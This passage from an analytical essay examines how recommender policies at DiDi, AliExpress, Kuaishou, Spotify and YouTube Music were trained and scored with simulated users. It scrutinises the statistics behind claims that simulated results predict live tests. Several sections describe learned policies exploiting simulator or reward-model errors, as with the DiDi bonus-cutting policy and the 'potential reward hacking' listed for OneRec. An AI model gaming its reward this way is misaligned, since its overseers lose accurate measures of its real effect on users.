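Without protection against prediction errors, the policy lost over 40% of its gain in orders when it moved to an unfamiliar simulator, as expected if it had learned quirks of the training simulators.

The policy trained without the filters exploited an error in the simulators. It had learned to save money by cutting bonuses, and it appeared to produce 8% more orders for 10% less money. When Chen and colleagues varied the bonuses in the simulators, they found groups of drivers who were implausibly predicted to complete more orders when the bonus went down. About 15% of drivers fell into one of these groups in every simulator. The policy's result held up in a simulator it hadn't been trained on because that simulator had the same error. DEMER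 had built all of these simulators, so its hidden policy hadn't removed the false pattern.

A new simulator fitted by the same method to similar logs is therefore a weak test of a policy. It can reveal errors from one random starting point or one city's data, but not errors the method produces every time. The filter for wrong-way responses worked because it is common knowledge that a larger bonus shouldn't discourage drivers. A music service has no comparable rule for which song a listener will like next.

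The safeguards also reduced the simulated gain in orders from 8.1% to 2.0%. Much of the lost gain clearly existed only in the simulator, but some may have been real, and we can't tell from the table how much. A policy limited to the bonuses each driver received in the past two weeks will not discover that a very different bonus works better.

Training on many simulators made the policy much more consistent. Sim2Rec earned rewards of 0.470, 0.483 and 0.479 in the three test simulators, while a policy trained without allowing for the reality gap earned 0.450, 0.241 and 0.027.

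The seven-day live test compared Sim2Rec with a policy trained on the same set of simulators by the same reinforcement learning algorithm, but without the network that infers z. Before the test, drivers in both groups received programmes from the same human policy. Sim2Rec improved the daily reward by 6.9%, compared with 0.1% for the simpler policy. Unlike the order counts in the earlier test, this reward accounts for the platform's spending.

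The comparison is well chosen because it isolates the value of working out how a driver behaves. The simpler policy was also trained across many simulators but barely improved on the human one, so that training was not enough by itself. But the test doesn't show that the safeguards help with real drivers, because the versions without them ran only in simulation, unlike Taobao's unconstrained policy.

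Competition between drivers could also have inflated this result. Chen and colleagues assume that drivers don't influence one another because they rarely know about each other's tasks, but drivers can take each other's passengers even so. The simpler policy's group stayed close to its earlier level, which suggests that it didn't lose many orders to the other group, unless its new policy made up for the loss. The report of the live test includes no simulated prediction. The ablation figures can't be used as one because they measure orders and costs separately, while the live figure is a combined reward.

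Another way to find errors that simulators share is to compare them with a small amount of real data. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Sim-to-Real Interactive Recommendation via Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the reward for each simulated step by

Δr = log p_real − log p_sim

where the two probabilities are those of moving to the next state in reality and in the simulator. If a response is twice as likely in simulation as in reality, Δr is log(1/2), or about −0.69, so the policy loses reward for relying on it. Two classifiers trained to tell real steps from simulated ones supply the estimate. The method needs real records of the relevant situations, which are scarce for a new policy. Wu and colleagues report an improvement of about 33% over other methods, but their "real" environment consisted of film and anime ratings from categories other than the ones in the simulator,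 and no live users took part.

### A model that scores search results

A model can stand in for users without simulating a whole session. In *AliExpress Learning-To-Rank*, Huzhang, Pang and colleagues (2020) used one model, the evaluator, to predict how many purchases a list of search results would lead to, and another, the generator, to look for the best order. The order matters because shoppers compare products. A small, expensive item can make the larger one next to it look like a bargain, even if nobody buys the small one. Fifteen products can be arranged in about 1.3 trillion ways, so logs contain hardly any of the possible arrangements.

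The evaluator reads a list from top to bottom, estimates the chance that a shopper buys each product given the ones above it, and adds up the estimates. The generator builds a list one product at a time and uses reinforcement learning to maximise that total. A third model, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated lists from logged ones. In the full system, EG-Rerank+, the generator gets extra reward for lists that look like logged ones.

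The team also tested the approach with a hand-written rule in place of shoppers, so they knew the true value of every list. The evaluator learned from 300,000 random lists, which gave it much better coverage than ordinary logs would. The scores below are expected purchases per list. EG-Rerank is the version without the discriminator, and RankNet* is a conventional ranking method that AliExpress had deployed.

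| Method | Evaluator's score | True score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankNet* | 5.59 | 5.54 | 0.05 |
| Monte Carlo control | 6.37 | 6.30 | 0.07 |
| EG-Rerank | 7.36 | 6.96 | 0.40 |

Monte Carlo control is another reinforcement learning method trained on the evaluator's scores. EG-Rerank found lists with much higher scores but also had by far the largest overestimate. It was still the best of the three by the true score. Its predicted advantage over RankNet* was 1.77 purchases and the true one was 1.42, an effect ratio of about 1.25. So an optimiser can exploit an evaluator's errors to some extent and still find a ranking much better than the old one.

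On the live site, EG-Rerank+ raised the conversion rate (the share of shopping activity that ends in a purchase) by more than 2% over a carefully tuned industrial model, a stronger baseline than the copying policies in the Taobao experiment. Huzhang and colleagues also found that the evaluator's scores agreed with live performance much better than standard ranking metrics did. One drawback is that the discriminator discourages unusual arrangements, including those that use one product to make another look attractive, which were part of the reason for the project.

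Yang Yu of Nanjing University co-wrote the Virtual Taobao paper, both DiDi papers and this one. Four successes on large platforms are encouraging, but they aren't independent replications.

### Reward models at Kuaishou

OneRec, Kuaishou's recommender, represents each video as a short series of tokens and generates recommendations much as a language model generates text. Its first version learned users' preferences from a reward model, which is trained to score recommendations in place of a viewer. Like AliExpress's generator, OneRec's can therefore raise its score by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of recommending videos that viewers prefer.

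Live results in the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) suggest that the scores were useful. The report compares OneRec with the existing system on two apps with about 400 million daily users. With OneRec alone, time spent in the app changed by +0.01% on Kuaishou and +0.06% on Kuaishou Lite. When a reward model also selected from the generated candidates, the gains were 0.54% and 1.24%. Used this way, the reward model can only choose from what the generator has proposed, which limits the harm from its errors.

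Two months later, the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) listed "potential reward hacking" among the limitations of the first version. Reward hacking is the same problem as simulator exploitation, with a reward model in place of the simulator. The report presents it as a risk of relying only on a reward model, and doesn't say in that passage that the team had observed it in the deployed system. The report also raises the more practical objection that generating and scoring extra recommendations takes so much computing power that training could cover only a small sample of users.

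The second version also learns from how real viewers respond. Because people spend longer on long videos, the team adjusted the watch-time reward for video length. The team also limited how much individual training examples could change the policy. Compared with the first version, the second increased time in the app by 0.467% on Kuaishou and 0.741% on Kuaishou Lite.

Those gains don't show how much harm reward hacking had done, because the team changed the model's architecture at the same time. The new design needs 94% less computation, which allowed a much larger model. It is more informative that live performance improved further when the training data reflected the traffic from OneRec's own recommendations. These data cover the situations that the new policy creates. However, collecting them exposes real viewers to the policy's mistakes, which simulation was supposed to avoid.

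Kuaishou's engineers still use models in place of viewers for some measurements. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a method that steers a generator towards high-reward items in the company's live-streaming service. One of the paper's offline measures is the average score that a deployed ranking model gives to the generated candidates, which the paper describes as a measure of how well the later stages of the recommendation system recognise them. If the rewards that steer the generator share errors with the ranking model, this score can rise without any benefit to viewers. The method also improved the hit rate, which doesn't depend on the ranking model's scores.

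## Comparing simulated and live rankings of playlist policies at Spotify

Engineers at Spotify trained a playlist policy on one model of listeners, scored it with another, and then tested it on real listeners alongside three other policies. In *Automatic Music Playlist Generation via Simulation-based Reinforcement Learning*, Tomasi, Cauteruccio and colleagues (2023) describe the simulated scores as "strongly correlated" with the live results. At least one later project has relied on that finding, although the comparison covered only four policies, one of which put tracks in random order.

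### Two models of a listener

A listener chooses a type of music, such as indie pop, and Spotify builds a playlist from a pool of suitable tracks. There are about 10⁸⁹ ways to choose and order 30 tracks from a pool of 1,000, far too many for a learning algorithm to treat as separate actions. SlateQ, the method used at YouTube, avoids this problem by assuming that people pick at most one item from a list, which doesn't suit a playlist because Spotify wants people to listen to most of it. Tomasi and colleagues instead had their policy choose one track at a time, while a user model predicted the response to each.

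The data for the user models came from experiments in which Spotify randomly shuffled the tracks in some listening sessions. If a policy always plays its top-ranked tracks first, it's hard to tell whether people finish those tracks because they like them or because they come first. Shuffling separates the two explanations, much as random rankings did at Taobao. But shuffling doesn't change which tracks are in a session, so the data may still contain little about tracks that the old policy would have left out.

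The team designed two user models. Both predict whether a listener will complete a track, skip it, or play it for longer than a set number of seconds. The non-sequential model, CWM, has the form

p(y₁, …, y_T) = ∏ p(y_t | i_t, u)

where y_t is the response to the track in position t, i_t describes that track, and u describes the listener and the context, such as the time of day. The sequential model, SWM, also takes into account everything that has happened earlier in the session:

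p(y₁, …, y_T) = ∏ p(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}, i₁, …, i_t, u)

If a listener has just skipped three tracks in a row, SWM can lower its prediction for the fourth, while CWM can't. SWM was more accurate, but the team found it much harder to train a policy against, so they used CWM for training and SWM for scoring.

### How the agent builds a playlist

The learned policy, which the team calls the agent, uses a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-term value of each action. The standard version has one output per action, so it needs a fixed set of actions, but Spotify's track pools keep changing and often have no tracks in common. The team's "action-head" version takes the current state and the features of a single candidate track as input and returns one value, Q, for that track. The agent scores every track in the pool, adds the one with the highest value to the playlist, updates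 the state and scores the remaining tracks again. This lets one network serve every pool, even those containing tracks that weren't in its training data.

Training adjusts the network's estimates towards

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where s is the state, a is the chosen track, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the tracks a′ that could come next. The reward r is CWM's predicted probability that the listener will complete the track. Two tracks with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 earn 1.4 in total, which is the number of completed tracks that CWM expects. The agent earns nothing extra if the playlist brings the listener back the next day.

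### Why there was nothing to plan

CWM can also build a playlist without reinforcement learning. A greedy ranking sorts the pool by predicted probability of completion and takes the top tracks. Tomasi and colleagues point out that this is the best possible policy under CWM. In the model, no track affects the response to any other, so a policy gains nothing by playing a weaker track for the sake of a later one. The team therefore expected the agent to match the greedy ranking.

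Their argument holds when every playlist has a fixed length, as in the paper's simulations. *Simulated Spotify Listening Experiences for Reinforcement Learning with TensorFlow and TF-Agents*, a blog post by the same team (Kanoria, Cauteruccio and colleagues, 2023), describes a simulator that can also end a session after a run of skips. That would make the order matter even under CWM. Suppose a session ends after two skips in a row, and the pool has one track that everyone completes and four that half of listeners complete. A greedy ranking plays the favourite first, for an expected 2.69 completed tracks. Playing it second raises the total to 2.88, because it interrupts a possible run of skips. A reinforcement learning method could learn this, but the paper doesn't claim that its agent learned anything similar.

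In one simulated comparison, the agent did worse than the greedy ranking. The team took sessions of 20 tracks from a public Spotify dataset, gave each policy the first five as context and had it order the other 15. Under SWM, the greedy ranking scored an average of 2.46, the agent 1.94 and random order 0.98. The agent's gain over random order was about 65% of the greedy ranking's. In a few sessions, SWM predicted that the listener would skip every track in the agent's ordering. The public data contain no information about listeners' tastes, which helps explain why all three scores are far below the maximum of 15.

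### Scoring a policy with a model it was not trained on

If CWM had both trained and scored the agent, the score would have included any errors that the agent had learned to exploit.

In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues measured how large this problem can be. They used reinforcement learning to train strategies for an automated flight-booking service on three simulated callers. The simplest caller responded only to the system's last action and had no consistent goal. A strategy trained and tested on this caller scored 129.9, while the best hand-written system scored 108.2 in recorded conversations with people. The same strategy scored only 62.9 on a more sophisticated caller with a simple representation of a goal. The simplest caller was also of little use for comparing the other strategies, which all scored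 roughly the same on it.

Spotify's evaluation resembles the more demanding of these tests, because Spotify trained the agent on the simpler model and scored it with the more detailed one. This offers some protection against simulator exploitation, but both models were trained on the same kind of shuffled sessions, so they may share errors, as DiDi's simulators did.

### What the live test could detect

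The live test ran for a week and covered 2 million users and 4 million sessions. The team randomly assigned users to five groups. One group received playlists from Spotify's production system, and each of the others received playlists from the agent, the greedy ranking, a random ordering or a cosine-similarity ranking. The cosine-similarity ranking sorts tracks by how closely each track's stored vector matches the listener's.

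The table shows results for the agent and the greedy ranking as percentage changes from the production system, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Average per session | Greedy ranking | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks completed | −2.9 (−39.4 to +33.6) | +10.2 (−26.8 to +47.1) |
| Completion rate | +10.0 (−6.5 to +26.5) | +5.4 (−14.8 to +25.6) |
| Skip rate | −5.5 (−18.8 to +7.8) | −7.8 (−23.5 to +7.9) |
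| Session length | +13.1 (−12.0 to +38.1) | +8.9 (−19.0 to +36.8) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The paper also reports two measures labelled "MSP", which probably stands for milliseconds played. On one of them, MSP per item, the greedy ranking was 14% below the production system, with an interval that only just excludes zero. This is the only one of the twelve published comparisons whose interval excludes zero, and one such result in twelve could easily happen by chance.

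Tomasi and colleagues set out to show that the agent and the production system did not differ significantly, and they treat this result as validation. But a test can fail to find a difference because it is too imprecise. The agent's interval for completed tracks includes both a loss of a quarter and a gain of almost half. To show that two policies perform about equally well, a team would have to decide in advance the largest difference it would accept, say 1%, and then show that the whole interval lies within that margin.

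Spotify can run much more precise tests than the 2023 one. *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (2026) describes a two-week test of a new ranking model on personalised playlists, also with millions of users. The new model increased streams by 0.75% and minutes played by 0.50%, and reduced skips by 0.61%. All three changes were statistically significant, but the 2023 test would have been too imprecise to detect effects of that size.

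The 2023 intervals are surprisingly wide for such a large test. If sessions were independent and the number of completed tracks per session had a standard deviation equal to its average, an interval of plus or minus 37 points would correspond to about 56 sessions per group. This test had an average of 800,000. The team may have calculated the intervals from coarser data, such as daily averages, but the paper doesn't explain.

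The same imprecision affects the comparison between the agent and the greedy ranking. In simulation on Spotify's data, their scores were almost identical. In the live test, the agent's estimate for completed tracks was 13 points higher, while its completion rate was about 5 points lower. If all the groups were about equally noisy, the interval for the 13-point gap would run from roughly −24 to +50. The live result is compatible with the similar performance predicted by the simulation, but also with a large advantage for either policy.

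### Four policies in the right order

To compare simulated and live results, the team used SWM to predict how many tracks listeners would complete under each policy. In most simulated sessions, listeners either completed most of the tracks or skipped most of them. An overall average would have hidden this split, so the team separated the two groups statistically and combined their typical scores. They also took logarithms and rescaled the values to between 0 and 1. The resulting score isn't a predicted percentage change in completed tracks, so it can't be used to calculate an effect ratio.

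The simulated scores and the live results broadly agreed. Random order did badly in both, cosine similarity did better, and the agent and the greedy ranking did best. The paper tabulates live results only for the top two and shows the others in charts. It describes the correlation as strong but doesn't give a coefficient.

The match between the simulated and live rankings is fairly weak evidence for the simulator. Four policies can be in 24 different orders, but the simulator put the agent and the greedy ranking practically level and the live test couldn't separate them, so a guess would match the results one time in 12. It was also predictable without a simulator that random order would come last. That left only the question of which of the other three was weakest, which a guess would get right one time in three. Cosine similarity was the obvious candidate, since it lacked the detailed information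 about tracks and listeners that the other two had.

A correlation coefficient can look impressive for the same reason. In this invented example, the simulator gets the three serious policies in exactly the wrong order:

| Policy | Simulated score | Live score |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A | 8 | 10 |
| Policy B | 9 | 9 |
| Policy C | 10 | 8 |

The Pearson correlation between the two columns is 0.94, almost entirely because random order is far below the rest. The Spearman correlation is only 0.2. A team that used this simulator to choose a policy for launch would pick C, which performed worst of the three in the live test.

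An earlier Spotify project shows how much harder it is to rank policies when there are more of them and none is obviously the worst. In *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms*, Gruson, Chandar and colleagues (2019) compared 12 ways of recommending playlists, which form 66 pairs, whereas four policies form only six. They estimated each method's success by reweighting logged responses rather than simulating users, then checked the estimates against live tests precise enough to separate all but one of the pairs. One version of the estimate put 47 pairs in the right order, which wasn't significantly better than chance, and ranked the fourth-worst method first. A better version got 54 pairs right, which was significant, and its top two were the real top two in reverse order.

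Kanoria and colleagues describe the 2023 result more generously. They report "directional alignment" for "numerous naive, heuristic, model driven, and RL policies", although the paper presents just one policy of each kind. They also say the agreement made large-scale use of reinforcement learning possible across Spotify.

*Affective Music Recommendation* (Chan, Bannister and colleagues, 2026) cites the Spotify correlation as a direct motivation for evaluating policies in simulation. It describes a music recommender for a health platform whose clinical users are mostly older adults, many of them with dementia. A bad experimental playlist could distress someone who can't skip a song or complain, so the team trained its policy entirely on simulated responses. That is a good ethical reason to avoid live experiments, but the Spotify study concerns whether people finish tracks, and it provides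 no evidence that a model can predict how music changes someone's mood. The health project also used the same model to train and score the policy, so it lacked the independent check that Spotify had.

### The agent that might have planned

Planning could help under SWM, because playing a familiar song early might make the listener more patient with the next one. Tomasi and colleagues trained a second agent on SWM, and it scored higher in simulation than both the first agent and the greedy ranking. They did not test it on real listeners, but estimated its live performance by extrapolating the relationship between simulated and live scores from the four policies they had tested. They hypothesised that it would beat the other two live.

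That estimate relies on the weakest parts of the evidence. It extrapolates beyond the range of the four policies used to establish the relationship, two of which are practically tied. The simulated scores also come from SWM, the model on which the second agent trained, so the only agent with something to plan lacks the independent scoring used in the first comparison.

It isn't clear how much planning the order of a playlist can improve it. In *The Importance of Song Context and Song Order* (2018), a recurrent network predicted the next song in a playlist about as well when the researchers shuffled the songs as when they left them in order. This is only indirect evidence, since the network predicted what somebody put next in a playlist, not what a listener would enjoy. SWM's greater accuracy doesn't settle the question either, because earlier skips can help predict later ones even if no track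 affects the response to the next. For example, someone in an impatient mood may skip track after track whatever is playing, and a better order wouldn't help them.

The live test therefore provides no evidence that reinforcement learning added long-range planning. The agent that went live had trained on a model in which sorting was already optimal, so at best it could reproduce the sorted list. To choose 30 tracks from a pool of 1,000, the greedy ranking scores each track once, while the agent makes nearly 30,000 evaluations because it scores the remaining tracks again after every choice. A live comparison between the SWM-trained agent and a greedy ranking, with the precision of Spotify's 2026 test, could show whether planning is worth the extra computation.

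## Choosing among policies by simulation at YouTube Music

Hsu and colleagues used a simulator at YouTube Music to assess finished policies, not to train one. They published simulated and live results as percentage changes in the same two quantities, so effect ratios can be calculated, unlike for Spotify, whose simulated scores weren't in units comparable to a live gain.

The policies control an onboarding screen that shows new users a scrolling list of artists. Users select the artists they like, skip the others and can press "Done" at any point. The list adapts to each selection. *Preference Elicitation for Music Recommendations* (Meshi, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) describes two aims that a policy must balance. One is to show artists the user is likely to select, because people who see a long list of unfamiliar names tend to give up. A model called pCTR ("predicted click-through rate")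 estimates that likelihood. The other aim is to learn the full range of the user's tastes. Someone who selects a metal band is likely to select similar bands, so a policy that relies on pCTR alone tends to keep showing metal and learns little about the user's other tastes.

### Creating users who have no history

Simulating newcomers requires an estimate of their tastes, but they have no listening history. The team therefore used data from people who had joined earlier. It took the artists each person listened to most during their first weeks on the service and assumed the person already liked those artists when they reached the onboarding screen. The logs offer some support for this assumption, since people were more likely to have selected artists similar to those they later played.

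The method is partly circular, because the service uses people's selections to recommend music. If the old policy showed someone mostly rock, they may have selected rock, received rock recommendations and listened to more rock than they otherwise would have. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the effect to weaken over a longer listening period, as people search for music themselves. The method also lacks listening histories for people who signed up and left immediately, who might be the people a new onboarding policy most needs to persuade to stay.

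Two recurrent neural networks produce the simulated behaviour. The first generates a user. The team draws a location and device type at the frequencies found in the logs, and the network then adds favourite artists one at a time:

P(user) = P(c) × P(q₁ | c) × P(q₂ | c, q₁) × …

where c is the location and device and q₁, q₂ and so on are the artists. Each choice depends on the earlier ones, so a user whose first two artists are K-pop groups will probably get more K-pop.

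The second network generates the session by predicting, for each artist on the screen, whether the user will select the artist and whether they will continue. It bases these predictions on the user's tastes, the artist, the responses so far, and how many artists the user has seen and selected. Simulated users can therefore lose patience during a session, although their tastes stay fixed. The team also assumed that people look at artists one by one, never scroll back and never undo a selection. This is less realistic on desktop computers, which show more artists at once, so the team studied only mobile users.

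### Connecting simulated users to the real service

The simulated users, built with Google's RecSim NG software, interact with YouTube Music's production system. For each simulated user, the simulator creates a test account and requests the onboarding screen. The production system returns the artists it would show a real person with that account. The simulated user responds, the system updates the list, and the final selections go into the account's profile.

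This avoids a weakness of the Taobao simulator, whose customers responded to ranking weights rather than products. It also lets a forecast include the effects of every other part of the system that affects what users see. A policy that does well in isolation can do worse when another component filters or rearranges its choices.

However, simulated selections must not affect real customers. If the service recommends artists partly by how often people select them, 200,000 simulated new users could change what everyone else sees. The team therefore stores the simulated data separately and adds it only when the simulator makes a request.

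### Three measurements of one policy

For the main test, the team trained the user model on data from an older onboarding policy and then ran it with a new policy that favoured artists with a high pCTR. The team also ran a live test and measured the results again after launching the policy. All three measurements cover a single location and device type. The table shows changes relative to the old policy, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

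| Measurement | Users | Artists selected | Artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live test | about 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to +3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to +1.07) |
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to +2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to +2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

Using the post-launch result as the live effect gives an effect ratio of 1.2 for artists selected and 1.3 for artists shown. Using the live test result instead gives ratios of −1.8 and 0.8.

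The live test was too imprecise to establish that the simulation failed, despite the ratio of −1.8. The simulated and live estimates for selections differ by 2.1 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 2.2 points.

The forecast for artists shown is better evidence for the simulator than the forecast for selections. The simulation predicted that users would see fewer artists before finishing, and the number fell by a similar amount after launch, with both intervals excluding zero. All three intervals for selections include zero, so the policy may not have increased them at all. The share of artists shown that users selected is a somewhat clearer measure, and it rose by about 2.4% in simulation, 2.0% after launch and 0.5% in the live test.

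The post-launch result also has a weakness, because it compares people who joined after the launch with people who joined before it. Hsu and colleagues state that they assume behaviour was stable over time, but a holiday or an advertising campaign could bring in newcomers with different habits, which could easily produce a shift of 1%. The simulation therefore agrees best with a comparison that wasn't randomised, while the randomised test was too small to support a firm conclusion. The team also doesn't say whether it recorded the forecast before seeing either live result.

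### Why a narrow interval can be wrong

The simulation's narrower intervals, which the team counts as a significant advantage, appear to cover only the sampling error from simulating a limited number of users. They leave out model error, the difference between how simulated and real users behave on average.

Simulating more users makes a forecast more precise, but it can also make the interval more misleading because it doesn't correct errors in the user model. Suppose a new policy really increases selections by 0.5%, but the user model would forecast 1.5% even with unlimited simulated users. With 200,000 simulated users, the interval might run from 0% to 3%, which includes the true increase. With 5 million, it would shrink to between 1.2% and 1.8%, which doesn't.

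Researchers who simulate factories, queues and other random systems call part of this problem input uncertainty, which arises because they estimate a simulator's inputs from limited real data. *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation* (2020) warns that this uncertainty can be much larger than the simulation's own sampling error, and that ignoring it can lead to "unfounded confidence". One way to measure it is to resample the real data many times, estimate the inputs from each sample and see how much the simulated result varies. *Quantifying Distributional Input Uncertainty via Inflated Kolmogorov-Smirnov Confidence Band* (2024) describes the usual goal as an interval that remains valid under both sources of noise.

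YouTube Music could account for uncertainty in the user model by retraining it on many resampled sets of logs and running the new policy against each version. The resulting interval would be wider and would reflect the uncertainty more accurately. It would still not account for errors shared by every version, such as the assumption that users never scroll back.

The number of users also explains little of the difference in precision. Intervals normally shrink with the square root of the sample size, so a simulation with 134,000 users would have had an interval of about ±1.8 points for selections, compared with about ±4.0 in the live test. The live calculation may include variation between days that a simulation lacks, or the simulated users may be more alike than real ones. Hsu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

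### When to trust a forecast for a new policy

A user model can lack counterfactual robustness even if it fits its logs perfectly. For example, it might predict that users will select 10% of the artists in a certain position, when that rate arose because the old policy put popular artists there. The prediction fails once a new policy puts an obscure artist there.

Hsu and colleagues accept that their approach can't guarantee counterfactual robustness. They argue that a simulator can still be useful if its training data are reasonably varied and the new policy isn't radically different from the policies that generated those data. They say that their study met both conditions and that this explains the good results.

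The condition about varied data is easy to meet, because the variety can come from different policies or from differences among users. The team recommends training on data from several policies and describes this as its own approach, but says it trained the model for the main test only on data from the previous policy. Users with different tastes still saw different artists, because onboarding adapts to each selection. But their choices provide little information about artists that the previous policy rarely showed to anyone.

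It is harder to tell whether the new policy was close enough to the old one, because the paper doesn't report how much they differed. The team suggests checking inside the user model whether a new policy puts users in states that resemble those in the training data, but warns that this may be difficult. Requiring the policies to be similar also limits what a successful forecast can prove. A policy similar to the old one will usually have a small effect, so a forecast of no change would be nearly right too.

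As a more direct check of robustness, the team measured how well the user model distinguished the artists that people selected from those they skipped. It scored 0.763 on the training data and 0.760 on logs from after the launch, so it predicted individual choices almost as well under the new policy. If the score is a standard AUC, as its name suggests, it depends only on whether selected artists receive higher probabilities than skipped ones, so a model that doubled every probability would score the same but predict far too many selections.

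The team proposes another check that would need no live test. The session network compresses everything a user has done so far into a list of numbers. If two different histories produce the same numbers, real users with those histories should behave similarly from then on. If they don't, the network has discarded information relevant to their later behavior. A model that passes this check would be more trustworthy, but the team doesn't report trying it.

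### The best of three models

The team also used simulation to choose among policies. It compared three new versions of the pCTR model in simulation and ran a live test of the one with the highest score. This version raised the click-through rate over the original model by 1.15% in simulation (interval −1.71% to +4.01%) and by 2.06% in the live test (interval 0.20% to 3.92%), an effect ratio of 0.56.

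The model succeeded in the live experiment and the team launched it, but simulation's contribution to that success is less clear. The simulated interval was wider than the live one and included a substantial loss. The other two versions were not tested live, so they might have done just as well.

The simulated gain was also about as large as chance would produce. When a team picks the option with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In one of its examples, reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. The standard error at YouTube Music was about 1.5 points, so three models no better than the original would produce a best score of roughly +0.9% to +1.2%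 on average. The lower figure applies if all three were compared with the same simulated run of the original model.

Live results can be inflated in a similar way. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) explains that a company that acts only on estimates above some threshold will, on average, overestimate the effects it acts on, especially when the estimates are noisy. The interval around the live gain of 2.06% only narrowly excluded zero, so if the team would have dropped the model after a weaker result, the real gain is probably somewhat smaller.

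### The best of nine settings

The next experiment used more candidates. The policy then in production scored each artist as

score = pCTR + λ × coverage gain

where the coverage gain measures how much the artist adds to the range of music the user has seen so far. A larger λ makes the policy show a wider variety. Production used λ = 0.1, and the team simulated nine alternatives from 0.001 to 10. The best was λ = 0.2, with 2.35% more selections than the production setting. The worst was λ = 10, with 2.12% fewer. All nine intervals included zero.

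How high would the best score be if all nine settings were really as good as the old one? The published intervals imply a standard error of about 1.7 points for each difference. According to a table from the University of Washington, the largest of nine independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.485. If the nine errors are independent, the best setting should therefore appear to gain

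1.485 × 1.7 ≈ 2.5%

by luck alone.

The errors are probably not independent, because the team seems to have compared all nine settings with the same simulated result for λ = 0.1. If that result was too low by chance, all nine differences would be too high by the same amount, which can't make one setting beat another. Suppose the noise is equally large in every run. Each setting's own share of the standard error is then 1.7 / √2, or about 1.2 points, and the expected gain for the winner is

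1.485 × 1.2 ≈ 1.8%.

The winning score of 2.35% falls between these two figures. The calculation assumes that errors are normally distributed and equal in size, and that the candidates share no error except what comes from the common baseline. If the team ran the same simulated users through every setting, the candidates would share more error and the inflation would be smaller.

The nine scores also vary about as much as they would if all nine settings produced the same policy. Their standard deviation is about 1.3 points, while chance alone would give about 1.2 with a common baseline and 1.7 with independent errors. There may still be a real effect at the upper end, where the losses grow steadily from λ = 2 to λ = 10.

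The team then tested three of the settings on real users. The table shows changes in selections relative to λ = 0.1, with 95% margins.

| λ | Simulation | Large live test | Effect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +0.07% ± 3.42 | −0.12% ± 1.88 | −0.6 |
| 0.05 | +0.84% ± 3.16 | +0.75% ± 1.22 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | +2.35% ± 3.32 | +0.79% ± 1.98 | 3.0 |

The policy that won in simulation gained only a third as much in the live experiment as predicted. Selection by chance is enough to explain the shortfall, so the ratio of 3 isn't good evidence that the user model exaggerates effects. Given the margins of error, the ratio of 1.1 isn't good evidence that the model is accurate either. None of the live results shows a definite improvement over the old setting.

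A policy with an inflated score can still be a good choice. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes the error in a winner's estimated value from regret, which is what a company loses by failing to pick the best option. Regret depends only on which option the company picks, and picking the one with the highest estimate kept regret low in the paper's simulations. It was therefore sensible to choose λ = 0.2 for a live test, though a gain of 2.35% was too much to expect.

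Berman and colleagues also compare ways of correcting the estimate and find that, when the options are similar, the best correction for bias is cross-fitting, which picks the winner with one part of the data and estimates its value with another. Each step uses less data, so the estimate is noisier. A simulator largely avoids this problem because it can generate more data. After choosing λ = 0.2, the team could have run the old and new settings again with fresh simulated users and reported only the second result. This would remove the inflation due to chance, but not the benefit a policy gets from exploiting errors in the user model.

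### Simulation against small live tests

In the abstract on Google's research site, Hsu and colleagues say that simulation predicts live performance "sometimes more reliably than live experiments", because it can run at a larger scale. Their claim in the published paper's abstract is weaker.

To test this, the researchers divided the large live test of the three λ settings into three shorter periods and treated each as a small live test. The full test ranked the settings by selections in the order 0.2, 0.05, 0.001. Simulation produced the same order, but two of the three shorter periods did not.

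An order of only three settings is easy to match by luck. The order in the full test is also uncertain, because λ = 0.2 beat λ = 0.05 by only 0.04 points, far less than either margin, and a repeat of the test could easily reverse them.

The sizes of the errors are more informative than the order. The next table gives the average distance, in percentage points, between each set of three predictions and the results of the full test. The last row gives the error from predicting that no setting will change anything.

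| Prediction | Artists selected | Artists shown |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| First live period | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Second live period | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Third live period | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| No change | 0.55 | 0.29 |

For selections, simulation was slightly closer to the full test's results than any of the live periods, but predicting no change was closer still. For artists shown, simulation was the least accurate. As the team notes, the comparison favours the live periods because each contributed a third of the full test's data. Separate small experiments would probably have been further off. Even so, three nearly identical policies aren't enough to show that simulation is more reliable.

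The team says that neither the simulation nor any of the three live periods predicted how the settings ranked on artists shown in the full test. That conclusion depends on the paper's printed ranking, which puts λ = 0.2 last even though its figures for the full test are +0.30% for λ = 0.2 and −0.29% for each of the other two settings. By those figures, λ = 0.2 ranks first, as it did in two of the live periods but not in the simulation.

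The argument from scale also fails for this experiment. The simulated margins for selections were about ±3.3 points, compared with ±1.2 to ±2.0 in the full live test. Reducing the simulated margins to ±0.5 would take roughly 44 times as many simulated users. Each simulated user needs a test account and makes requests to production software, which may be why the experiment didn't use more of them.

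A more useful test would include a policy that performs badly in simulation. The team added λ = 0.001 to see whether simulation could rule out poor policies, but the simulator had predicted almost no change for it. The larger losses predicted at λ = 5 and λ = 10 remain unchecked. Hsu and colleagues recommend testing some apparently inferior policies live, in case the simulator has underestimated them.

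### After the onboarding screen

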